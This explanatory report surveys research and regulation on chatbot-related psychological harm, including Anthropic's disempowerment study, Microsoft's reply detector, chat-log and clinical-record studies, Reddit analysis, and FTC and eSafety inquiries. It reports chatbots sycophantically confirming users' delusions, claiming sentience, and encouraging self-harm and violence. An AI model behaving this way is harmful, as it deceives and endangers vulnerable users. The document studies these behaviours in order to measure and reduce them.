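These comparisons treat the concern scores as correct, but Claude produced the scores. If Claude and the classifiers both overlook the same kind of harm, comparing them won't reveal it.

Anthropic also examined Clio's clusters at other times of uncertainty, including when it released a feature that let Claude operate a computer in October 2024, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules forbid. In nearly all these cases, Anthropic was looking for people who misused Claude. Finding people whom Claude might have harmed required analysing the logs differently.

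### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied those questions to 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group.

They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland, or distort their value judgments by pressing them to put the economy ahead of wildlife they care about. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their position,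 and if they submit it, their action doesn't fit their values.

Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as a harm. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less able to live by their values.

Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They also measured four "amplifying factors", which don't distort anything by themselves but may make distortion more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, one for each of the three kinds of distortion and four amplifying factors.

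| What the model graded | What a severe case looks like | How common severe cases were |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
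| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in acute crisis or may be in immediate danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user can't function without the chatbot | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user submits to the chatbot as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

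About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, showed severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations on each of the three scales, according to Anthropic's own summary of the study.

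The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, and its rate was below 1%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who the users are, and a chatbot that behaved the same way as Claude but attracted fewer programmers and more people with relationship problems would have a higher one. The percentages are approximate, and a chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships and lifestyle at about 9.5%.

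The team had Claude describe the relevant behaviour in each conversation, then grouped the descriptions as Clio does. This solves the problem with Nadia's conversation, because the description now covers what Claude did as well as what she asked for. In one cluster of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude wrote romantic messages for users word for word, including emojis, and advised them how many hours to wait before replying.

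Outright fabrication was rare. Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality through sycophancy, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users generally sought confirmation that they were right and built on it when they received it, and in most of the clusters the distortion grew as the conversation went on. When people asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages, the conversations tended not to escalate, and the user returned for help with each new decision.

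Clustering also exposed a grading mistake. In some conversations marked for authority projection, the user had told Claude to call them "Master", which was the reverse of what the team had in mind. A count alone would have included these conversations without anyone noticing.

Higher levels of each amplifying factor mostly went with higher rates of disempowerment potential. That could help a company decide which conversations need attention, but some of the association may come from the grading itself, because the same model graded both the factors and the potential from the same transcript, and their definitions overlap. For example, a user who writes "you know better than me" is projecting authority and quite possibly also handing over a decision.

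The team checked the grades against one person's labels for 50 conversations, which gave 350 comparisons across the seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. One-grade errors matter when the headline figure covers only severe cases, because a moderate case graded as severe raises it. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the initial screening also removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential or a moderate or severe amplifying factor.

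Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential became more common during 2025, and users rated them more favourably than average.

### Why one transcript shows potential better than harm

Nadia's conversation ends when she says that she is sending the message. She may be relieved to have broken off contact if Marta has treated her badly for years, or she may regret the message by the weekend if Marta was just working a double shift on the birthday. The transcript is the same in either case. A reader can judge from it that the conversation was risky, because Claude diagnosed someone on thin evidence and wrote a message with serious consequences. To know whether the conversation harmed Nadia, the reader would have to know what Marta is like, what Nadia values and what happened next.

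Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to the doctor. The patient depends on the doctor for treatment and for understanding the illness, so there is potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. Privacy restrictions limited the team to one transcript at a time. If Nadia opened a new conversation the next day to say that she regretted everything, they couldn't have connected the two.

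Occasionally a transcript does contain evidence of what happened to the user. A user may return to the same conversation and say "I should have listened to my own intuition", or describe something they did because of a false belief. Sharma and colleagues looked for such signs in conversations with moderate or severe potential. They found signs that Claude had actually distorted a user's view of reality in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the whole sample), and signs of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%). Some users who had adopted conspiracy theories reported ending relationships, losing money or getting into legal trouble, and most of them still held the beliefs.

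The team found no signs of distorted value judgments. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a person who has adopted a chatbot's values may experience them as their own.

Sharma and colleagues think that their figures probably understate the true rates, since many people who regret something never go back to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but the figures could also be too high. The team had only a handful of real examples for testing the classifiers that detect actual distortion, and a few hundred false positives among 1.5 million conversations would change the results considerably.

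Measuring the potential for disempowerment can also make good advice look dangerous. A woman whose husband hits her might ask Claude whether the relationship is abusive, hear that it is, and follow its plan for leaving. A classifier could reasonably record that Claude judged someone's character and directed a major decision, though few people would say that it had disempowered her. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that in an emergency a user's safety should come before their autonomy. But the 8% figure for relationships will still include some conversations that helped people.

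### Counting what the chatbot does

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, all at Microsoft, make a more modest claim in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026). They examined only the chatbot's replies, counting eight behaviours that earlier research connects with psychological harm, and did not try to infer what had happened to the user.

Four concern how the chatbot presents itself. It claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. The others concern its relationship with the user. It asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, offers itself as a replacement for human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy. The definitions are narrow. "I'm happy to help" doesn't count as claiming an emotion, for instance, and a chatbot may discuss theories of consciousness as long as it doesn't claim to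 be conscious.

Each behaviour is only a risk factor, and one instance may mean nothing, so Akpinar and colleagues want companies to count the behaviours over time. Concentrating on the model's replies is also practical, because a company can change its model more easily than its users and needn't label anyone as vulnerable or delusional.

Having a large language model check every reply for all eight behaviours would be expensive, so the detector works in two stages. It first turns the reply into an embedding, as Clio does with summaries. Eight simple statistical models, one for each behaviour, then use the embedding to estimate how likely the reply is to contain that behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues set the thresholds low enough to let through at least 90% of the true cases in their tuning data, accepting that many harmless replies would get through too. A large language model, which they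 call the judge, checks only these candidates. It checks each one three times, and the majority result is used.

The team tested the detector on replies that a person had labelled. Averaged across the eight behaviours, its precision was 0.86 (about 86 of every 100 flags were correct) and its recall was 0.76 (it found about 76 of every 100 real instances). The judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. Adding the first stage therefore removed most of the judge's workload and some of its false positives, but slightly more real instances were missed.

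On the test data, the first stage reduced the number of calls to the judge by 73%. In a sample of 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat, it reduced them by 97.1%, because the behaviours are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so the first stage flagged few replies as candidates. Without this reduction, monitoring a popular chatbot might be too expensive for a company.

However, the reported results for WildChat seem inconsistent. The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. The detector flags only replies that the judge has confirmed, so it should hardly ever flag more than the judge does. Repeated runs of the judge can differ a little, but a gap this large suggests an error in the figures.

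Akpinar and colleagues trained the detector on synthetic conversations. They used a language model to write prompts that might provoke each behaviour, put them to several chatbots and collected 47,062 replies. Language models also labelled the training data, and their labels agreed with one human annotator's on 92.4% of the cases that person checked. This method avoided using customers' conversations and produced many examples of behaviour that is rare in real logs. But the team excluded prompts that asked for role-play, which is common on companion apps. On excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, the judge alone flagged more than a quarter of replies for claiming a body. Most of these contained stage directions between asterisks, which role-players use to describe a character's actions. The statistical models flagged far fewer replies. Akpinar and colleagues can't say whether the judge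 was wrongly flagging fiction or the statistical models were missing real cases. The two-stage detector's precision on these excerpts was about 0.76, but the team checked too few to be sure.

The detector did better on conversations from the people Moore and colleagues studied, all of whom reported psychological harm. In the small set of public examples, nearly 97% of its flags were correct. In a larger set of 705 conversations, the behaviours came in runs. For example, after the chatbot encouraged attachment in one reply, it was about seven times as likely as average to do so in the next. This supports counting the behaviours over time, but it doesn't show that longer runs do more damage, and Akpinar and colleagues say someone still has to compare such counts with what happens to users.

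The narrow definitions make the results easier to trust but limit what they cover. ChatGPT repeatedly told Allan Brooks that his formula was important, but this counts as one of the eight behaviours only if it also promised to agree with him in future. Claude's diagnosis of Marta doesn't count either. The reality distortion scale used by Sharma and colleagues would apply to both conversations, but a model has to decide which beliefs are false and how much is at stake, and two careful people might disagree about that.

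### Who chooses what to count

In all this research, the company decides what to measure and what to publish. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that commercial developers often withhold their logs for competitive reasons, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the same pressure. For the December 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers helped to define disempowerment, chose which week to sample and used Claude to grade Claude's conversations. The study covered only Anthropic's own consumer product, so it excluded people confiding in companion apps that other firms had built on Claude. Steven Adler's warning that companies prefer to publish what flatters them applies even if every published number is correct.

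Company researchers have a reasonable reply. Tamkin and colleagues say that they published Claude's most common uses even though the information could help Anthropic's competitors, and that they changed Clio after consulting civil society groups. They withhold some details for safety reasons. For example, they don't disclose how many clusters Clio uses, because a spammer could work out how large a network can grow before it shows up as its own cluster. Sharma and colleagues published their full grading instructions so that other companies could make the same measurements. They also reported that Claude had encouraged delusions, a finding that reflects badly on Anthropic. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, included their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, in its 2026 programme.

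Such unflattering results make it less likely that the published studies are a whitewash, but readers still can't tell what the companies measured and didn't publish. The shared instructions provide only a limited check, because outsiders can apply them to WildChat but not to the conversations Anthropic sampled. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, which is good for privacy but means that eventually even its own staff won't be able to repeat the count.

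Outsiders could do more with a detector like Microsoft's, since it needs only the text of a chatbot's replies and no access to the company's systems. Akpinar and colleagues tested their detector without the cooperation of Replika's maker, using 2,123 excerpts that users had posted on Reddit.

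## Starting from people who say they were harmed

Anthropic's researchers could see that Claude had written something risky, but they seldom learned what happened to the user afterwards. Many clinicians and independent researchers prefer to start with someone whose life has gone wrong, establish what happened, and work back to the conversations. In their view, harm is something that happens to a person, such as a psychotic episode or a lost job, and a message can't prove that it happened.

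Psychiatrists are used to working this way. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic drug, he had improved only a little. His parents reported that he had become more secretive and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A company that read his messages to the chatbot might never have learned that he was in treatment or that the treatment was failing.

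Knowing the patient can also make the chatbot look less important. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that chatbot use was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, and users and their relatives have been writing to him since. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he asks for case reports from clinicians who have examined the patient, then interviews with patients, then experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity. He is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but calls his opinion uninteresting until someone has tested it.

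Others think there is already enough evidence to regulate. In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author want chatbots to go through something like drug approval, followed by continuous monitoring and public reporting of adverse effects. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment.) They admit that their evidence is anecdotal. It also mixes real injuries with stress tests, including one in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old. Bad answers in these tests are evidence of risk, but they don't show that anyone was harmed.

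### Nineteen people and their chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and asked for their chat logs. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events described in the logs. Relatives supplied some of the material, and one of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

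The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels for things that users and chatbots did, then later cut the list to 28. User labels include expressing a delusion, declaring love and describing suicidal thoughts. Chatbot labels include claiming to be sentient, dismissing contrary evidence and helping with violence. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted. The team counted a score of 7 as a match for most labels, but required 9 for those about self-harm and violence and for a few others.

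To check the model, they took 20 messages for each label, ten that the model had flagged and ten at random, and had three people judge each one. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of these 560 messages. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

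Given how often the model and the people each said yes, they would have agreed by chance on about 49% of the messages. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is roughly 0.29 ÷ 0.51. The exact figure is 0.566, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human judges agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a similar measure for several raters.

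Most of the model's errors were false positives. It missed 8 of the 191 messages to which people applied the label, and flagged 116 that they had rejected. The random half of the sample is the better guide to the whole collection. In that half, the model applied a label 49 times and the human majority 25 times, so the model's counts are probably too high on average. Some labels were much more reliable than others. People confirmed 13 of the 14 messages the model had labelled as claims of sentience, but only 3 of the 10 it had labelled as the chatbot helping with violence.

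The 15.5% of user messages that showed delusional thinking is an average across participants, as is the 21.2% of chatbot messages that claimed or implied the chatbot was sentient. Averaging this way keeps one participant, who supplied 121,415 messages, from dominating the results. The figure of more than 80% for sycophancy is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives more than 70%. The sycophancy category is also broad, since it includes both telling users that their ideas have historic importance and summarising what they have just said, as a good listener would.

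Romantic interest and claims of sentience were associated with longer conversations. For each label, the team estimated how many messages remained after a message with that label, compared with messages at the same relative position without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either side declared romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed sentience. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

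The findings about suicide and violence are based on few messages, so two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged. They confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of 81 messages and violent thoughts in 82 of 133. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

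The last of these figures is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives it as 17%, perhaps because it was confused with the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. The researchers checked all the users' violent messages by hand but not all the chatbot's replies, and the label for those replies is the one people confirmed 3 times out of 10. Only two participants sent more than four violent messages each. Even so, some of the replies leave little doubt. One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought it had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he first resurrect her and then take revenge with her at his side.

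### Choosing cases by their outcome

Everyone in the study reported harm, and the team dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among chatbot users in general. The study also had no comparison group. To learn whether sycophancy distinguishes dangerous conversations, the team would have needed logs from people who talked to the same chatbots for just as long and came to no harm. If the chatbots flattered those people in 80% of messages too, an analyst couldn't use flattery alone to identify who was in trouble. Moore and colleagues say that their labels describe what happened to these participants and shouldn't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others. Similarly, 81% of the chats with a known model involved GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is more dangerous than its rivals, because it may simply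 have been what most people were using.

The sample also leaves out people who haven't noticed that they were harmed. People who volunteer for such a survey have usually come to see the experience as harmful, or have a relative who does. Someone who still believes that the chatbot is a prophet has no reason to answer an advertisement about harm, and may be worse off than the people who answer it.

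A sample like this is much better at showing that something can happen and the order in which events unfold. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another started with career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

Known cases can also be used to test new models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of real conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people. The researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had another model judge that reply for 16 behaviours. They then returned to the original transcript and repeated this at the user's next message. The test therefore measures what a model would write at each point in a conversation that had already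 gone wrong. It can't show whether a better reply early on would have changed the user's course.

| Replies judged | Delusional behaviour by the chatbot | Discouraging harm when relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | Not compared here |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

Comparing the second and third rows is a fairer way to judge OpenAI's progress than comparing the first and last, and it still shows a large improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it did much better when the team ran it again on the same conversations. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had picked those stretches for their harmful replies. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so anyone who collects its worst answers and asks again will usually get better ones, even if the model hasn't changed.

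Part of the gap may also be because the rerun lacked the hidden instructions and the memory of earlier conversations that ChatGPT may have had at the time. If so, the test makes all the models look safer than they are in use. Consistent with this, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the team added 350 earlier messages. All the models showed some of the behaviours, and newer and larger models weren't reliably better on every one.

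### Ten million clinical notes

Patients' records contain cases that nobody volunteered. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched 10,712,856 notes from the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT. The terms appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients.

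Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all 181 notes, decided whether chatbot use had potentially contributed to the patient's symptoms, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They included cases where a chatbot fed a delusion or mania, but also cases where a patient with an eating disorder used one to count calories or someone asked one about suicide methods. They judged that 38 patients met this standard. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

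"Potentially contributed" is an easy standard to meet, and the team did not claim to have shown cause. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents drawn from the news, and its entry on the study makes a stronger claim. According to *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, chatbot use had "directly led to" worsening illness and even suicides. The database also logs the whole study as one incident, so a count of entries would give these 38 patients the same weight as a single accident.

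Thirty-eight out of 53,974 patients is about 0.07%, but this isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody had systematically asked the patients whether they used one. The 38 would be 0.7% of chatbot users if a tenth of the patients used one, and 0.14% if half did. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, notes that there are few estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health.

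The number of cases is uncertain too. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had written down. He also thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes over time. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that even patients who mention using a chatbot may not say what they told it. But clinicians have more reason to record a chatbot that made someone worse than one that helped with a routine task, so the split of 38 harmful cases to 52 others may overstate how harmful chatbots are for these patients.

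An American study found a similar number of cases in a larger group. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee who had received mental health care. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, it found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of all the patients. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and to bring on symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

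Bergson and colleagues also compared these 28 patients with 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned a harmless use of AI. Of the 28, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 in the other group. This suggests that patients may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But clinicians look for an explanation when they meet a newly psychotic patient, and may be more likely to record that a chatbot was to blame.

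Other comparisons in the paper are weaker. The team says that its 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the second figure is five times the first. OpenAI's figure also covers users with possible signs of illness in a given week, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt figure covers patients whom staff had linked to a chatbot over more than three years. The paper reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but so did more than half of the study period and much of the growth in chatbot use.

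### Half a million Reddit posts

Most people who have a bad experience with AI never see a psychiatrist about it, and some of them complain online. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The team, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or distress about it.

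The team wanted the list of harms to come from users rather than experts, so they gave the model no existing list to start from. The model first extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks", from a summary of each post, producing 1.6 million in all. It then merged these in batches of 200, in two rounds, until about 43,000 remained. The team ranked the concepts by how many posts mentioned them, put the top 20,000 into a single prompt, and asked the model to arrange them in two levels. The model produced 12 categories containing 47 narrower harms, then assigned each post to the harms it described.

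Two researchers compared this list with the AI Risk Repository, which experts at MIT compiled from the literature. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 types of risk, partly covered eight and missed three large, abstract ones, such as the concentration of power. The repository had no specific category for several of the Reddit users' complaints. Delivery drivers and other gig workers described pay algorithms that they found deceptive. Employees described the extra work they had to do when managers imposed AI tools that couldn't yet do the job. Users also found that companies were training models on their data without their consent, and that their opt-outs reset after an update.

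Another harm missing from the expert list was grief over the loss of an AI companion. About 8,500 posts were about it, more than half of them in three forums. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Some people wrote as if someone had died. Others only missed the model's tone and resented being called delusional, so these posts may not all describe a harm.

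The collection is so broad that its total of 575,000 posts is hard to interpret. The most common category was user frustration, which applied to 45% of posts. When two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected, they agreed that 35 described AI harm. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the selected posts don't. The researchers also found one harm among 50 posts that the model had rejected. One post is weak evidence, but the same rate across the millions of rejected posts could mean up to 100,000 missed harms. Rowe and colleagues accepted more wrongly included posts in order to miss fewer harms.

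The ranking step is a bigger problem for finding new harms, because it favours concepts that many people have already posted about, and a harm is rarest when it is new. The paper also says that its approach can show the effect of a product change within days. The posts appeared within days, but the team built its categories from all 18 months at once, so an analyst running the system in August 2025 might not yet have had a category for grief. The method is cheap to rerun, which would help if someone were looking for new categories.

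Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues warn that their list probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. The list also leaves out anyone too ill to write a post and, like the chat-log study, anyone who doesn't think they have been harmed. The team read only posts of at least 50 words and no comments, so short complaints and replies from people with the same problem are missing.

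### Reports without a denominator

Drug regulators have long worked with evidence like this. Doctors and patients send them spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected side effects. A cluster of unusual reports can justify an investigation, but regulators can't calculate the rate of the side effect from it, because they don't know how many people took the drug without trouble or how many had trouble and never reported it.

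Suppose that a health authority receives 40 reports of delusions among users of chatbot A and 10 among users of chatbot B. From these counts alone, chatbot A looks four times as dangerous. The authority would also need to find out the rest of the information in this invented table.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 10 |
| Number of users | 40 million | 2 million |
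| Reports per million users | 1 | 5 |
| Share of cases that anyone reports | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Actual cases | 4,000 | 100 |
| Actual cases per million users | 100 | 50 |

Once the authority learns how many users each chatbot has, B looks five times as dangerous as A. But B's users are ten times as likely to report a problem, perhaps because a newspaper has written about B, and after allowing for that, A is twice as dangerous as B. Even the last row includes people who would have become ill anyway. Separating them from the people whose delusions were caused by the chatbots takes other methods, such as randomised trials.

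The 19 cases in the chat-log study are like the 40 reports, but with far more detail about each one. The Danish and American records add the total number of patients, but not how many of them used chatbots. Reddit posts are the least suited to estimating a rate, because one angry person can post ten times and nobody knows how many satisfied users didn't post. Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who studied news accounts of chatbot psychosis, plans to search anonymised records at South London and Maudsley, a London mental health service, to see how often chatbots come up and among which patients. His search would still count only mentions of chatbots, and clinicians could get closer to the number of users by asking every patient the same question about chatbots, whether or not the patient seemed to have a problem with one.

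AI companies know roughly how many people use their products, whereas drug regulators have to estimate this from sales or prescriptions. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised records of harm and of borderline cases, in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. Some companies might do so voluntarily, and some laws now require reports of serious incidents. The borderline cases would be especially useful because they could provide the comparison group that the chat-log study lacked.

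## Evidence that public authorities demand for themselves

Public authorities can order an AI company to answer questions, require it to report every year or after an accident, or give researchers a right to its data. Supporters of these powers argue that a company has little reason to volunteer evidence against its own product. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, points to social media, where it finds that companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm and a shortage of public data delayed intervention. It adds that waiting for science alone won't produce solutions in time. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots.

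### Questions that companies must answer

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven providers of companion chatbots to describe their products and users. The providers were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC says its commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders. It issued them under a power known as 6(b), which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

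The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required figures that only the companies can produce. For each month and age group, each company had to report the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile for chat sessions per day, session length and minutes spent on the product. It also had to count complaints by topic and describe any research it knew of that linked the product to harm or to longer use. For minors, it had to list the "behavioral signals" that trigger a review. The FTC defined a negative impact as any actual or potential adverse effect, including one from excessive use, so a company couldn't leave out dependence by arguing that nobody had been injured.

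Two of the FTC's requests are relevant to the case of Allan Brooks, whose appeals to OpenAI's support staff had no effect. Each company had to say what action it took on every chatbot output it had connected with a negative impact, and to produce documents about concerns its own employees had raised. Honest answers would let the FTC tell whether warnings inside a company ever reached someone able to act on them.

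The usage figures show less than they seem to, because percentiles describe a group of users that changes from month to month. If casual users abandon an app, the median time rises even if no remaining user chats for longer. The 95th percentile also doesn't show how extreme use is among the top 5%. If five hours a day is already above the 95th percentile, a user who goes from five hours to fourteen, as Brooks did at his worst, leaves it unchanged.

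The public sees much less than the FTC does. The agency may publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and its staff often need years to finish such a study, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, still described the report as forthcoming. He said it could give lawmakers empirical evidence for a debate that revolves around anecdotes (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The FTC had not published the report by early December.

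The FTC has opened a separate investigation that could lead to enforcement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which wasn't among the original seven, over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

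Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked narrower questions and published the answers within months. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to the makers of four companion apps, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, about their practices between July and September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the number of user reports that each company confirmed as breaches of its own rules. For self-harm material, Character.AI confirmed 642, Chai 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI had no figure because its rules didn't mention self-harm, so a report about it couldn't count as a breach.

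Readers can't use these numbers to rank the apps by danger. Character.AI is the most popular of the four among Australian children, and it had 37 people working on trust and safety, while Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated trust and safety staff. A company without such staff may well confirm fewer reports. None of the counts would include a user who complained of being unable to stop using the app, unless the company had a rule against that.

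The answers about detection were more useful. eSafety asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, which assesses whether a text expresses positive, negative or neutral feelings, to notice when a user was becoming distressed, and none did. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said that it classified users' intentions instead. This objection is reasonable, since people write tragedies on the app for enjoyment. Character.AI matched messages against a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm, and said that it was developing a sentiment tool. eSafety also asked how often the companies' filters made mistakes. Chub AI had no error rates, Nomi no longer recorded some of its rates and had never known others, and Chai gave only ratings of "high", "medium" or "low".

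eSafety did not test any of these claims, and they don't all fit together. Its findings list Chai among the companies that failed to direct users to help when they wrote about self-harm. Yet Chai told eSafety that it passed such messages to a separate model that provided "resources and de-escalation". A regulator that relies on written answers can't settle a question like this, though an inspector with a test account might do so in minutes.

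The notices led Character.AI to remove its chat function for Australians under 18 and Chub AI to withdraw from the country, changes that eSafety welcomed in March 2026. But withdrawal also hides any remaining users. Before it left, Chub AI showed Australians who searched for certain characters a message suggesting that they use a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Anyone who takes that advice now appears in the company's records as a user from another country.

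### Standing duties to report

Besides answering a regulator's questions about the past, companies can have a standing duty to monitor their systems. The EU's AI Act places two standing duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as people use it. Article 73 requires them to report any serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The duty to report arises once the company has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, so the company makes the first judgment about its own responsibility.

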